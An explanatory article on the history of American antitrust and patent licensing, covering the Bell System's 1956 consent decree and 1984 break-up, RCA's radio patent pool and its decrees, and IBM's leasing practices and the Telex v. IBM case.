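The lawsuit affected Bell's behaviour long before it ended. In 1947 Bell Labs had invented the transistor, which switches or amplifies an electric current as a vacuum tube does, but is much smaller, more reliable and more efficient. Historians think Bell's managers avoided charging high prices for transistor licences because they did not want to draw attention to the company's power during the case. Its engineers had another motive, since they expected to learn from other firms' improvements, according to *Fostering the Diffusion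 of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021).

In April 1952 more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how the transistor worked and how to make it, which included a visit to a Western Electric factory. More than 30 companies then took a licence on standard terms. Each paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. Bell cut the royalty rate from 5 per cent of the transistor's price to 2 per cent in 1953. Sony, then a struggling young company, took a licence that year, and by 1957 it had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal, a Bell researcher, to mass-produce transistors.

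Nagler and colleagues compared later citations of Bell's transistor patents with citations of similar patents from other firms. Citations of the transistor patents jumped after 1952. Firms that had attended the course increased their work on transistors the most relative to their earlier patenting, but most of the additional patents came from inventors who had not attended. Citations did not rise further when the royalty fell to zero in 1956. Access to the patents and to Bell's practical knowledge seems to have mattered more than the size of the royalty.

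Watzinger and colleagues estimate that citations of the transistor patents rose by 52 per cent. They advise caution about that figure because there may be no fair comparison for such an exceptional invention. Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chip maker Intel, nevertheless called the 1949 lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

### How the Defense Department helped to prevent a break-up

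Bell Labs helped invent the Allies' best radar systems during the Second World War, and Bell later ran the Sandia laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons. The Defense Department did not want the case to disrupt this work. With the department's support, Bell got the case frozen in early 1952 on the grounds that the country needed the company for the war in Korea.

After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, Bell lobbied to have the case dismissed. The attorney general, Herbert Brownell, asked the company to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In 1954 AT&T sent the Justice Department a list whose only major item was a promise to license its patents at reasonable royalties. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". Investors seem to have liked the direction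 of the case. By early 1954, AT&T's shares had outperformed those of other large companies by about 11 per cent, and the sharpest rise coincided with a meeting between Brownell and Bell's managers about a settlement.

The consent decree of 24 January 1956 left the Bell System intact. It required Bell to license its existing patents free of charge to anyone who applied, apart from General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which already had cross-licences with it. The requirement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. Bell could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. *Compulsory Licensing* (Gilbert, 2019) adds that firms taking licences to these later patents had to offer Bell their own relevant patents on similar terms. The decree also barred Bell from any business other than telecommunications.

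Officials called the 1956 decree a "major victory". A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 1959 that the settlement was "devoid of merit", because Western Electric was still the Bell System's exclusive supplier.

### Measuring the effect of free licences

The decree gave economists an unusual chance to measure how patents affect later inventors, because it changed access to Bell's patents without changing the structure of the industry. Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. An inventor who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it, even though the licence was now free.

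Patents attract fewer citations as they age, so a simple count before and after 1956 would mislead. The researchers compared each Bell patent with other owners' patents published in the same year, in the same technology class and with the same number of citations before the lawsuit. They used only Bell patents published before 1949, so that Bell could not have changed what it patented in response to the case. They matched 4,533 of these to a total of 70,180 comparison patents. The working paper's main estimates of average citations per patent each year are as follows.

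| | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Citations of the matched patents fell by 0.064. If citations of Bell's patents had fallen by the same amount, they would have dropped from 0.179 to 0.115. They fell to 0.135, which is 0.020, or 17 per cent, higher.

Small and new inventors accounted for most of the gain. Watzinger and colleagues found that citations of Bell's patents rose by 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors who had filed their first patent within the previous ten years and held few patents. Citations by larger and older firms rose by only 6 per cent, too little to rule out chance. Before the decree Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of sales, with lower rates for firms that offered their own patents in exchange, which a start-up with no patents could not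 do.

The estimate assumes that, without the decree, citations of Bell's patents and of the matched patents would have followed the same path. They did follow nearly the same path from 1949 to 1954. Four firms, including General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, offer a further check because they already shared patents with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new. Their citations of Bell's patents did not rise. The increase also did not come from scientists who had left Bell and taken their knowledge with them, because former Bell inventors and their co-inventors cited its patents less than before.

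The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Another draft of the research, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the rise in citations at only 7 per cent. The working paper starts its count in 1955, since companies could already see the settlement coming. The published 2020 version shows the gap opening in 1956 and closing around 1960 or 1961, as many of the patents expired. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports the published estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that nobody would have made the new inventions without Bell's.

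The researchers also counted all new patents, whether or not they cited Bell. In narrow fields where Bell held at least one of the freed patents, other firms' patenting rose by about 25 per cent relative to similar fields and stayed higher after the freed patents expired. This rise began in 1953, before the decree, so the decree can't explain all of it. The transistor licences probably explain part of it, but the rise was still significant when the researchers left out computer patents.

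Bell did not cut back much on research. It built on its own patents slightly less often, but its laboratories grew from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. Regulators set Bell's telephone charges so that it earned a steady return on its investments, which protected its income when it lost the royalties. A firm without that protection might respond to free licensing by spending less on research.

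### Why free licences did not open the telephone market

About 42 per cent of the freed patents concerned telephones and telegraphs, but Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in follow-on innovation in that field. Almost all the additional citations came from inventions unrelated to telecommunications, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles. This suggests that patents were not the main obstacle for inventors of telephone equipment, who would otherwise have gained at least as much from the decree as other inventors.

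They favour the explanation that a licence let competitors make telephone equipment but gave them nobody to sell it to. Bell's operating companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. For example, a small manufacturer with a free licence might spend $500,000 designing a better telephone. If it earns a profit of $5 on each one, it must sell 100,000 to break even. In an open market of one million customers, it would need to win a tenth of them. But if Bell serves 850,000 of those customers and won't connect the new telephone, the firm would need to win two-thirds of the remaining 150,000, and the investment would no longer make sense even with a free licence.

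Judge Stanley Barnes, who was involved in the case, had predicted this in 1954. He called licensing at reasonable rates "only good window dressing" because he thought Western Electric was already too far ahead for it to help anyone catch up. He later defended the decree, arguing that keeping Bell inside a regulated industry would be enough to prevent excessive prices and the exclusion of other suppliers.

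The researchers tested whether there was less left to invent in telephony, and found that Bell kept patenting telephone inventions at a healthy rate and that other inventors cited these patents in much the same pattern as Bell's other patents. Gilbert accepts the result but attributes it to regulations that protected AT&T from competition. The two explanations are compatible, since Bell would have found it much harder to keep refusing connections if regulators had forbidden it. Licensing alone worked better against Xerox, whose competitors could sell copiers directly to offices without connecting them to anything Xerox owned.

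### Carterfone and the return of the antitrust case

Regulators began to deal with the connection problem in 1968. AT&T's terms of service banned customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied, such as the Carterfone, which linked a two-way radio to an ordinary telephone. The FCC struck down the ban and ruled that customers could attach outside equipment if it did not harm the network. AT&T then made customers rent a protective device from it to connect other firms' equipment to its lines. In 1971 regulators also forced Bell to connect its network to MCI, which carried long-distance calls by microwave radio.

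These rulings opened parts of the market, but Bell still controlled the local networks and chose which equipment to buy for them. In the 1970s Western Electric still made 82 per cent of American telephone equipment, and AT&T carried 85 per cent of long-distance calls, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer's *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022). Bell may also have had a stronger reason to exclude competitors than an unregulated firm would. Regulators kept its local charges down, so it could gain by shutting rivals out of the equipment and long-distance markets, where rules on profits were looser. How much this mattered is debatable, because the FCC's job was to prevent such exclusion.

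In 1974 the Justice Department sued again. It accused Bell of refusing to connect competing long-distance companies and other manufacturers' equipment, and of steering its operating companies' orders to Western Electric. The Defense Department again asked for a settlement. This time William Baxter, who ran the government's case, said he would fight it "to the eyeballs". The trial opened in 1981, and AT&T agreed to a break-up in January 1982.

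### What the 1984 break-up changed

On 1 January 1984 the local operating companies left the Bell System and became seven independent regional companies, known as the Baby Bells. They had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks, and they could not manufacture equipment. This removed their reason to favour Western Electric. Its share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The number of American firms making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

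Watzinger and Schnitzer measured the settlement's effect on invention by comparing fields in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the settlement, American inventors filed about 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted (plausible range 7 to 31 per cent), or some 1,065 extra a year from 1982 to 1990. The patents also covered a greater variety of technical approaches and shared less wording with earlier patents.

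Bell Labs had been the main argument for leaving the company alone. The break-up reduced the Bell companies' combined patent filings by about 107 a year, or 24 per cent, but they produced as many highly cited patents as before. Other firms' gains were far larger than this loss.

The 19 per cent rise in patents probably reflects real invention, because research spending in telecommunications also jumped after the break-up. Congress created a new patent appeals court in 1982 that strengthened patent owners' rights, which may have led firms to patent more, but firms in the comparison fields could benefit from that change too. The rise came after the FCC had spent decades trying to open the market with rules on Bell's conduct, and after the 1956 decree had given competitors free use of thousands of patents.

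## The radio patent pool of RCA and its partners

RCA took over Marconi's American business in 1919. Within two years, RCA and its partners, mainly General Electric (GE), AT&T and Westinghouse, had combined nearly all the important American radio patents. The pool ended a deadlock in which no company could lawfully make a good radio. It also let RCA decide who else could enter the industry and what they paid, and RCA kept some of that power until 1958.

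### The vacuum tube deadlock

By the 1910s a good radio needed a vacuum tube, a sealed glass bulb in which a heated wire gives off electrons. John Ambrose Fleming's tube had two working parts, the wire and a metal plate, and could detect radio signals but not amplify them. Lee de Forest added a third part, a grid between the other two. A small change in the grid's voltage caused a large change in the current, so his tube could amplify a signal.

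Marconi's American company owned Fleming's patent. In September 1916 a court ruled that de Forest's tube infringed that patent, and that Marconi's company had infringed de Forest's patent on the three-part tube. Howeth explains that nobody could then lawfully make the three-part tube unless both firms agreed.

GE, AT&T, the inventor Edwin Armstrong and the US government all claimed rights to the feedback circuit, which returns part of a tube's output to its input to pick up weak signals. AT&T had bought de Forest's patent, and the government had seized German patents during the war. The Supreme Court did not settle the dispute until 1934. In 1919 a Navy investigator, Edwin Loftin, reported that none of the Navy's suppliers owned enough patents to build a complete transmitter or receiver without infringing someone else's.

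During the war the government got round the deadlock by accepting the legal risk itself. A law of July 1918 made patent owners claim compensation from the government instead of suing its suppliers. Some claims were inflated. Marconi's American company listed 350 patents it thought the government had infringed, then cut the list to four when it understood how officials would judge them. But the law did not cover radios sold to private buyers. In January 1920 the Navy warned GE and AT&T that merchant ships could not buy the tubes they needed to receive one another's signals properly, which put lives at risk.

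### How the Navy and General Electric created RCA

GE owned the Alexanderson alternator, a machine that generated radio waves powerful enough to carry messages reliably across the Atlantic. After the First World War, the British Marconi company offered about $3 million for 24 of them, and later offered another $1 million, but it wanted exclusive rights. American naval officers did not want British firms to dominate long-distance radio as they dominated submarine cables.

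In April 1919 Rear Admiral Bullard and Commander Hooper met GE's directors in New York and persuaded them to break off the talks. GE had spent more than $1 million developing the alternator and now had no buyer for it, so GE and the officers planned an American company that would use it. According to Howeth, the company was to have a monopoly of long-distance radio but license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers. The navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, hesitated to sign an agreement that seemed to create a monopoly and wanted to consult Congress first, but GE went ahead without him.

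The British owners of Marconi's American company had good reasons to sell. According to Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*, the US Shipping Board would not let the company equip the Board's ships unless it could show that Americans owned more than half its stock, which it could not do. The British also feared that Congress would ban foreign control of radio stations. They sold GE 364,826 shares on 5 September 1919, and GE set up RCA in October. RCA's rules allowed only American directors and limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the voting stock.

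### How the partners divided radio

In November 1919 GE and RCA agreed to share their radio patents. RCA became the only seller of GE's radio equipment and promised not to manufacture any itself. AT&T joined in July 1920, when it and GE gave each other free use of all their current and future radio patents for ten years. United Fruit, a banana company with an interest in a radio manufacturer, joined in March 1921.

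Westinghouse first tried to compete with RCA by buying into the company that held Reginald Fessenden's patents and paying $335,000 for Armstrong's patents and some related ones. But RCA had already made agreements with the main foreign radio companies, so Westinghouse had hardly anyone in Europe to exchange messages with. It could still threaten to block RCA with its patents, and it used them to get good terms when it joined the pool in June 1921.

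| Company | Main patents it brought | Its share of the business |
|---|---|---|
| GE | Alternator, improvements to tubes | Making 60 per cent of the equipment RCA sold |
| Westinghouse | Fessenden's and Armstrong's circuits | Making the other 40 per cent |
| AT&T | De Forest's tube and feedback circuit | Telephone and telegraph by wire, and radio telephony linked to its network |
| RCA | American Marconi's, including Fleming's tube | Selling the equipment and carrying radio messages |
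| United Fruit | Crystal detectors for receivers | A limited cross-licence |

These agreements gave RCA rights to more than 2,000 patents. They divided the field by application, so two partners could use the same invention without competing for the same customers. RCA made similar agreements with the leading British, French and German companies. Each company received exclusive use of the others' patents in its own country, and the agreements were meant to last until 1945. Maclaurin calls this the first international radio cartel.

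The partners had not foreseen broadcasting. They had treated equipment for amateurs as a minor item in their agreements, and the vague terms led to disputes when the public began buying radios to listen to programmes. AT&T later sold its RCA shares.

### Keeping tubes from competitors

The pool made it legal to manufacture the three-part tube, but only RCA could sell GE's tubes to the public. RCA refused to supply competing ship-radio companies, or shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Many of its managers had come from Marconi's company, which had once refused to exchange messages with rival sets. Hooper complained to Owen Young, RCA's chairman, that these managers were trying to build the same kind of monopoly. In April 1921 the Navy warned GE and AT&T that their agreement might appear to be "furthering a monopoly rather than breaking it".

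RCA began to allow its tubes on competitors' ship stations in 1922. Howeth judged the conditions so strict that no competitor could accept them and survive for long. RCA also wanted to use more than 140 government-owned patents, but would not give the government a licence in return.

RCA found the home market harder to control. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, far more than RCA and its partners could supply. Seventeen other firms had licences that Armstrong had granted before selling his patents to Westinghouse. They sold receivers without tubes, and customers added tubes that RCA had sold for amateur use. In May 1923 RCA sued one of these firms, A. H. Grebe, claiming that such receivers infringed its tube patents.

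The House of Representatives had already asked for an inquiry, and the Federal Trade Commission (1924) completed its report on the industry in December 1923. It warned that if RCA won this argument in court, the decision "will prevent all competition in the sale of complete sets" (quoted in the magazine Radio Broadcast). The commission then issued a complaint against RCA and seven other companies. It accused them of forming a monopoly to keep control of the industry after their existing patents expired, according to Time's *Radio Monopoly?*. The commission dismissed the complaint in 1928.

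The accusation about expiry had some basis. Fleming's patent ran out in November 1922, and several firms soon sold tubes to the public. But the partners had agreed to share future inventions as well as existing ones, and RCA kept buying patents from outsiders. It had some 4,000 by around 1930 and about 10,000 in 1954. RCA could therefore replace old patents with new ones, unlike the Bell System, which had lost its telephone monopoly when two patents expired.

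### What a licence cost a small manufacturer

In 1927 RCA began offering receiver manufacturers a package licence, which covered a group of patents for a single royalty. *Independent Radio Manufacturers Start Battle* (Schuette, 1927) describes the terms. A manufacturer paid 7.5 per cent of the invoice price of its radios, including cabinets, loudspeakers and batteries. It also had to license its own patents to RCA and its partners at a reasonable price, and it needed RCA's consent to transfer the licence to a new owner. Schuette spoke for the manufacturers fighting RCA, so his comments are partisan, but later sources confirm the main figures.

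The licence covered only tuned radio frequency receivers, not superheterodynes, which convert incoming signals to a fixed frequency that is easier to amplify. David Sarnoff, RCA's vice-president, said the superheterodyne circuit did more than anything else to distinguish RCA's products from its competitors'.

Licensees also had to pay at least $100,000 a year, according to Radio Retailer & Jobber (1929). A small manufacturer that sold 10,000 radios a year at $60 each, including the cabinet, would owe 7.5 per cent of $600,000, or $45,000. The minimum would raise that to $100,000, which is $10 a radio or nearly 17 per cent of its sales. A competitor that sold 50,000 of the same radios would pay $225,000, or $4.50 each. The small firm would have to sell more than 22,000 radios a year to pay the same rate.

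In 1929 RCA stopped charging royalties on cabinets but kept the minimum royalty. The large manufacturer's royalty would fall to $3 a radio, while the small manufacturer's would stay at $10.

Hazeltine Research, which developed radio circuits but did not make radios, offered its 570 patents to any responsible manufacturer for about 1 per cent, according to a 1950 U.S. Supreme Court ruling. RCA had many more patents, and more important ones, so its higher rate was not necessarily excessive. Its minimum payment is harder to defend, because the firms that used the licence least paid the highest effective rate. By 1930 RCA had licensed only 34 receiver manufacturers and 14 tube manufacturers, according to Time.

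### The courts reject the tube clause

Clause 9 of RCA's licence required manufacturers to buy the first set of tubes for every radio they made from RCA. Rival tube makers therefore could not sell to RCA's licensees for use in new radios, however good or cheap their tubes were. The receiver of the bankrupt De Forest Radio Company, along with others, challenged the clause under the Clayton Act, an antitrust law that forbids such conditions if they may substantially lessen competition.

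RCA's defence appeared strong. The clause took effect around July 1927, and RCA dropped it about a year later, after the court ordered a temporary halt. The independent tube makers gained ground in the meantime.

| Year | Independents' share of tubes | RCA's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 34% | 66% |
| 1927 | 38% | 62% |
| 1928 | 46% | 54% |

The judge, Hugh Morris, was not persuaded. In *Lord v. Radio Corporation of America* (1929) he pointed out that the clause had run for only a short time, during which the industry was switching from battery radios to mains-powered ones. Some independents had sold tubes far below cost to stay in business. He reasoned that RCA could have destroyed nearly all competition in tubes by signing up more licensees on the same terms. The Clayton Act allowed a court to act before that happened, and he banned the clause in November 1929. The Supreme Court later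 refused to overturn the result, according to Time's *RPA v. RCA*.

### The 1932 decree separated RCA from its owners

In 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA and its partners under the Sherman Act. The case ended without a trial, in the consent decree *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), dated 21 November. The court had dismissed AT&T from the case earlier that day. GE and Westinghouse had to give up half their ordinary RCA shares within three months and the rest of their holdings within three years, and their people had to leave RCA's board. The companies could no longer treat the pool's licences as exclusive or enforce agreements on which business each could enter.

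The decree did not order compulsory licensing, cap royalties or make RCA give up any patents. It postponed a decision on the foreign agreements for up to two and a half years. GE and Westinghouse could now compete with RCA, but other manufacturers still needed RCA's licence. RCA also kept the right to collect royalties on its former partners' inventions. In the mid-1950s, *Licenses and Royalties*, an article in RCA's company magazine, still discussed payments for inventions that GE, Westinghouse and AT&T made before the end of 1954.

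RCA reported in Radio Age that it had cut its royalty on radios to 5 per cent in 1932 and 2.25 per cent in 1940, although the decree required neither cut. But the Justice Department came to believe that the partners had kept dividing the market. In 1956 the trade magazine Broadcasting reported the department's charge that a later agreement had left radio and television patents to RCA, telephone inventions to AT&T, and power equipment to GE and Westinghouse.

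### The 1958 decree freed the patents

The government sued RCA again in November 1954, this time over its patent licensing. Manufacturers had to license all of RCA's radio patents and pay the same royalty however many they used. A manufacturer therefore saved no royalties by designing its own circuit to avoid an RCA patent, and an independent inventor had to persuade manufacturers to pay for his invention on top of the RCA package. The government argued that this discouraged other firms from doing research. Its case was not certain to succeed, because the U.S. Supreme Court (1950) had held that Hazeltine's package licence, which also charged for patents the manufacturer did not use, was not in itself a misuse of patents.

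A competitor, the radio and television manufacturer Zenith, hurt RCA first. After fighting Zenith in court for 11 years, RCA settled for $10 million in September 1957. RCA then offered most of its licensees new agreements with no royalties on black-and-white televisions. Its royalty income fell from more than $20 million a year to almost nothing, according to Television Digest's *RCA Patent Decree* (1958).

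In 1958 a grand jury also brought criminal charges. RCA chose not to contest them, and a judge fined it $100,000, less than two days' worth of its former royalties. The civil case ended with a consent decree on 28 October 1958, which had these main terms:

- RCA had to license its existing radio and television patents, about 12,000 of them, free of charge to anyone who applied.
- It had to put 100 colour television patents into a new pool. Manufacturers could join without paying, but had to contribute any colour patents they owned. Those who stayed out could license RCA's patents at a reasonable royalty.
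- It had to license the patents it gained over the next ten years at reasonable royalties, and let manufacturers choose which ones they wanted.
- For ten years, it could not buy patents from outside inventors unless a court agreed, and it had to supply technical information to licensees at roughly cost.

RCA kept its factories and its broadcasting network, NBC. It could still charge for new inventions and ask licensees for certain patents in return, at a reasonable royalty. The decree did not cover other fields such as computers and medical electronics. Several manufacturers told Television Digest that the decree made little immediate difference, since they had stopped paying RCA after the Zenith settlement. But the decree made the free licences last for the life of the patents, whereas RCA's new agreements ran for only five years. The technical information also gave licensees practical knowledge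 that the patents alone might not provide.

### Evidence on whether pools help invention

A pool can save an industry from years of lawsuits. Radio Broadcast described how most leading American car makers, though not Ford, agreed in 1915 to share their patents with each other free of charge. A pool can also be convenient for outsiders, who need only one licence. RCA often bought important patents at great expense and added them to its package, and Television Digest suggested that manufacturers might end up paying more in total once they had to deal with each patent owner separately. RCA's size also helped it take risks. By 1958, before colour television had caught on, RCA and NBC had spent almost $130 million developing and promoting it.

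Historical evidence suggests that pools can nevertheless slow invention. Lampe and Moser (2009), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, studied the first American pool, which sewing-machine manufacturers ran from 1856 to 1877. Patenting fell, especially among members. Firms can patent less without inventing less, but sewing speed, measured in stitches per minute, also improved more slowly. Progress picked up again only after the pool dissolved.

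Their larger study covered pools in 20 industries in the 1930s, when the government relaxed antitrust enforcement in the hope of ending the Depression. They used 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948 to compare 433 narrow fields that contained pooled patents with 828 related fields that did not, before and after each pool formed, as Written Description's *Lampe Moser on Patent Pools* (2012) explains. Applications fell by 16 per cent in the pooled fields relative to the others. Pool members filed only 3 per cent of all the applications, so most of the drop must have come from outsiders.

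The version published as *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (2016) measures the effect differently and finds a 14 per cent decline for each additional patent in a pool. Neither figure proves that every pool does this much harm. Firms may have formed pools in fields where they already expected fewer inventions, and the pools studied faced unusually little antitrust supervision. RCA's pool was also older than those.

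The 2012 working paper, also called *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, attributes the decline to pools that combined competing technologies. Two firms with different designs for the same product each have a reason to improve their own, but if they share their patents, an improvement by one no longer takes customers from the other.

RCA's pool combined patents that blocked one another with patents on competing designs. A manufacturer needed both Fleming's and de Forest's tube patents, so sharing them allowed production to start. Armstrong's feedback receiver and GE's tuned radio frequency receiver were different ways of picking up a broadcast, and Schuette argued that their owners should have been competing. The partners could have ended the deadlock by sharing only the patents that blocked one another and keeping the rival receiver designs under separate ownership.

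## IBM's leases and interfaces, and the makers of compatible machines

RCA's power came from patents that every radio manufacturer needed. International Business Machines (IBM) also held thousands of patents, but it relied mainly on leases and, later, on its control over how the parts of a computer connected. Competitors responded by making compatible machines, which could replace an IBM product or work alongside one. These competitors began with tape drives in 1966 and later copied whole computers.

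### Punched cards and the 1936 ruling

Before computers, large offices kept records on punched cards. Clerks punched holes in the cards to represent data, and machines sorted the cards and added up the figures. IBM's machines read a card by making electrical contact through the holes. IBM leased these machines instead of selling them, and a lease ended if the customer used cards that IBM had not made. IBM's only remaining competitor, Remington Rand, used the same kind of lease, and the two firms had agreed not to sell cards to each other's customers.

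In *International Business Machines Corp. v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court ruled that IBM's condition broke the Clayton Act, the law a court had used against RCA's tube clause. IBM was selling 3 billion cards a year, 81 per cent of the total. It argued that its patents covered the cards, but the Act forbade such conditions whether the leased machine was "patented or unpatented". IBM also argued that poor cards would cause errors and damage its reputation, since a speck of carbon could conduct electricity where there was no hole. The Court answered that other firms could make good cards, and that IBM could instead require customers to use cards that met its specifications.

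The federal government already made its own cards under a special lease that raised its rent by 15 per cent. IBM's income averaged $9.7 million a year from machines and $3.2 million from cards, so a typical customer spent about $33 on cards for every $100 of rent. The government instead paid an extra $15 in rent, so it saved money only if it could make those cards for less than $18, or 55 per cent of IBM's price. It made large quantities, which suggests that IBM charged far more than the cards cost to produce.

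The trial judge, Woolsey (1935), had given IBM six months to cancel the illegal terms and notify every user. But the ruling still let IBM refuse to sell its machines, and it did little to open the card business. Twenty years later another court order required IBM to give up any card-making capacity above half the national total, unless real competition developed within seven years.

### The 1956 decree

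That order settled a case the Justice Department had brought in January 1952. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination* summarises the charges that IBM only leased its punched-card machines, charged a single price for rental and repair, and restricted customers from attaching other equipment or experimenting. Customers who experimented anyway had to give IBM rights to whatever they invented. By 1955 IBM was offering computers on the same lease-only basis.

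The lawsuit concerned punched-card machines, but the government insisted that the settlement cover computers too. Its lawyers told the court that the decree would otherwise be "obsolete before it is operative", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995). IBM accepted the consent decree *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956) on 25 January, one day after the Bell System's. Much of it followed an earlier order against United Shoe Machinery. These were the terms that mattered most to competitors:

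- IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, at a price reasonably related to the rent, and pay its sales staff as well for a sale as for a lease.
- It had to sell spare parts to owners and independent repair firms, and train outside repairers for five years.
- It could not stop customers from altering its machines or attaching other equipment, except where this would make maintenance substantially more expensive.
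- It had to license its existing patents in the field, and any it gained over the next five years, to anyone who applied. It could charge a reasonable royalty on most of them, but existing patents on cards and card-making machinery were free.

The journalist Wiener credits the decree, which required IBM to sell its machines, with starting the independent businesses that leased and traded IBM equipment. From the mid-1960s these firms competed with IBM by buying $2.6 billion worth of one IBM computer family at full price and renting the machines out for less than IBM charged. The decree's licensing terms probably mattered less, since even a judge who ruled against IBM in 1973 described its more than 10,000 patents as "freely licensed". Patents were a more serious obstacle in photocopying, where IBM began competing with Xerox in 1970.

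### System/360 gave rivals something to plug into

The leasing firms bought System/360 computers, a family that IBM introduced in 1964. The computers came in several sizes, but they ran the same programs and shared a standard interface between the processor and peripherals such as printers, tape drives and disk drives. A customer could add a drive or move to a larger processor without replacing everything else. By 1969 System/360 accounted for 70 per cent of IBM's American sales, according to ebbemunk.dk's *IBM fighting the Plug-Compatible Manufacturers*, a summary of court records and business-school case studies.

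The standard interface also helped competitors. Telex, an Oklahoma company, already made tape drives for other computer manufacturers, and in 1966 it won a contract to replace IBM drives at the chemical company DuPont. Telex spent only $42,000 designing the connection to IBM's computers, according to Christensen's (1973) ruling in a later dispute between the two firms, *Telex Corp. v. International Business Machines Corp*. The number of companies making such "plug-compatible" equipment rose from two or three in 1966 to about 100 in 1973. Telex's income from computer products grew from $870,000 in 1967 to almost $57 million in 1971.

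The competing tape drives cost 25 to 50 per cent less than IBM's and performed about as well. Their makers had lower costs partly because they could wait to see which IBM products succeeded and copy only those. They also sold to customers who already had an IBM computer, so they did not have to design a whole system or write its software, which took about 30 per cent of IBM's development spending. But copying doesn't explain the whole price gap. IBM later cut its prices sharply and still expected a profit of more than 20 per cent, so its original prices must have left competitors plenty of room to undercut it. Some of Telex's drives were also better than IBM's, as IBM's own staff acknowledged.

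In 1970 the makers of compatible machines had only 13 per cent of the tape drives and 6 per cent of the disk drives attached to IBM computers. IBM still had reason to worry, because peripherals made up 50 to 75 per cent of the price of a computer system. In January that year it learned that the federal Bureau of the Budget wanted government agencies to consider its rivals' cheaper equipment. A recession was also making private customers more careful with money.

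### New connections, longer leases and shifted prices

IBM's first reply, in September 1970, combined a new connection with a price cut. It put three existing disk drives in one cabinet, called the 2319A, and connected them to an adapter inside its newest processor instead of to a separate control unit. Competitors had not yet copied this connection. Three drives with the old control unit rented for $2,875 a month, and the new arrangement for $1,550. Christensen found that IBM had presented a price cut as a new product to avoid lowering the rent on drives already in use, which would have cost it about $120 million a year.

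In December IBM extended the lower prices to older computers. Its competitors cut their own prices, and Telex persuaded its supplier to charge 28 per cent less. The competitors' orders soon recovered.

IBM's next step was the Fixed Term Plan of May 1971. Customers had been able to return rented equipment at 30 days' notice. Now they could get 8 per cent off the rent of disk drives, tape drives and printers by signing for one year, or 16 per cent off by signing for two. A customer who ended a two-year lease in its first year paid a penalty of five months' rent.

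Suppose a drive normally rents for $1,000 a month, so a customer on the two-year plan pays $840. Six months into the lease, a competitor offers an equivalent drive for $700. Switching would save $140 a month for the remaining 18 months, or $2,520, but the penalty is $4,200. To make switching worthwhile at that point, the competitor would have to charge less than about $607 a month, or 28 per cent below IBM's discounted rent.

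By December 1971 IBM estimated that competitors' monthly sales of tape drives had fallen by 62 per cent and of disk drives by 48 per cent. The penalties may not have caused the whole fall. Many customers paused buying to see what would happen, according to ebbemunk.dk. When Telex questioned 20 customers in March 1972, only three said that the plan had significantly influenced their decision to cancel an order, and they gave other reasons too. Most of IBM's competitors were offering long leases before IBM did.

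IBM raised its processor prices in July 1971, which put further pressure on firms that made only peripherals. For example, a customer might pay IBM $600 a month for a processor and $400 for peripherals, while a competitor offers the same peripherals for $360. If IBM raises the processor to $650 and cuts the peripherals to $350, its total price is still $1,000, but a customer who had been saving $40 a month with the competitor's peripherals would now pay $10 more than IBM's total by keeping them. An IBM manager wrote that the combined effect of the plan and the price rises would "probably be a wash".

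In the summer of 1972 IBM also redesigned its System/370 computers, the successors to System/360, to build more of the memory and the disk controls into the processor cabinet. The year before, an IBM report had said that adding another firm's memory to the basic memory of a System/370 computer might be "an impossible task". Control Data, Intel and others managed it anyway, and announced memory for the new models at prices well below IBM's.

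### Telex v. IBM

Telex sued in January 1972, and Judge Sherman Christensen heard the case without a jury. In September 1973 he awarded Telex $352.5 million, which he reduced to $259.5 million in November. To reach the lower figure, he estimated Telex's losses at $117.5 million, subtracted $31 million, mostly for advantages that Telex had gained unlawfully, and tripled the remaining $86.5 million, as antitrust law requires.

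Christensen found that IBM had never priced below cost, but he objected to IBM's purpose. Its task forces had worked out how far particular price cuts would reduce the profits of Telex and another maker, Memorex, and IBM offered the new leases only on products that faced compatible competition. He accepted, however, that building memory and disk controls into the processor was a real technical improvement, because it shortened the wiring and saved on cabinets, cooling and power supplies.

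His decision depended on treating equipment for IBM computers as a separate market. If the market included equipment for every maker's computers, IBM's share looked much smaller.

| Product | IBM's share of units attached to IBM computers, 1970 | IBM's share of the value of all makers' shipments, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Tape drives | 80% | 46.6% |
| Disk drives and similar storage | 94% | 30.4% |
| Printers | 99% | 38.3% |

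In January 1975 a federal appeals court reversed the award. In *Telex Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1975), the Tenth Circuit held that the wider market was the right one, because a manufacturer could cheaply adapt a drive from one company's computers to another's. Telex had done this itself with a tape drive designed for IBM computers, which it offered to owners of RCA computers. The court also ruled that IBM's price cuts and leases would have been ordinary competition even if IBM did have a monopoly. Norgaard (1976), in *Monopolization of Computer Peripheral Equipment*, called this the first major decision in a series of antitrust cases against IBM.

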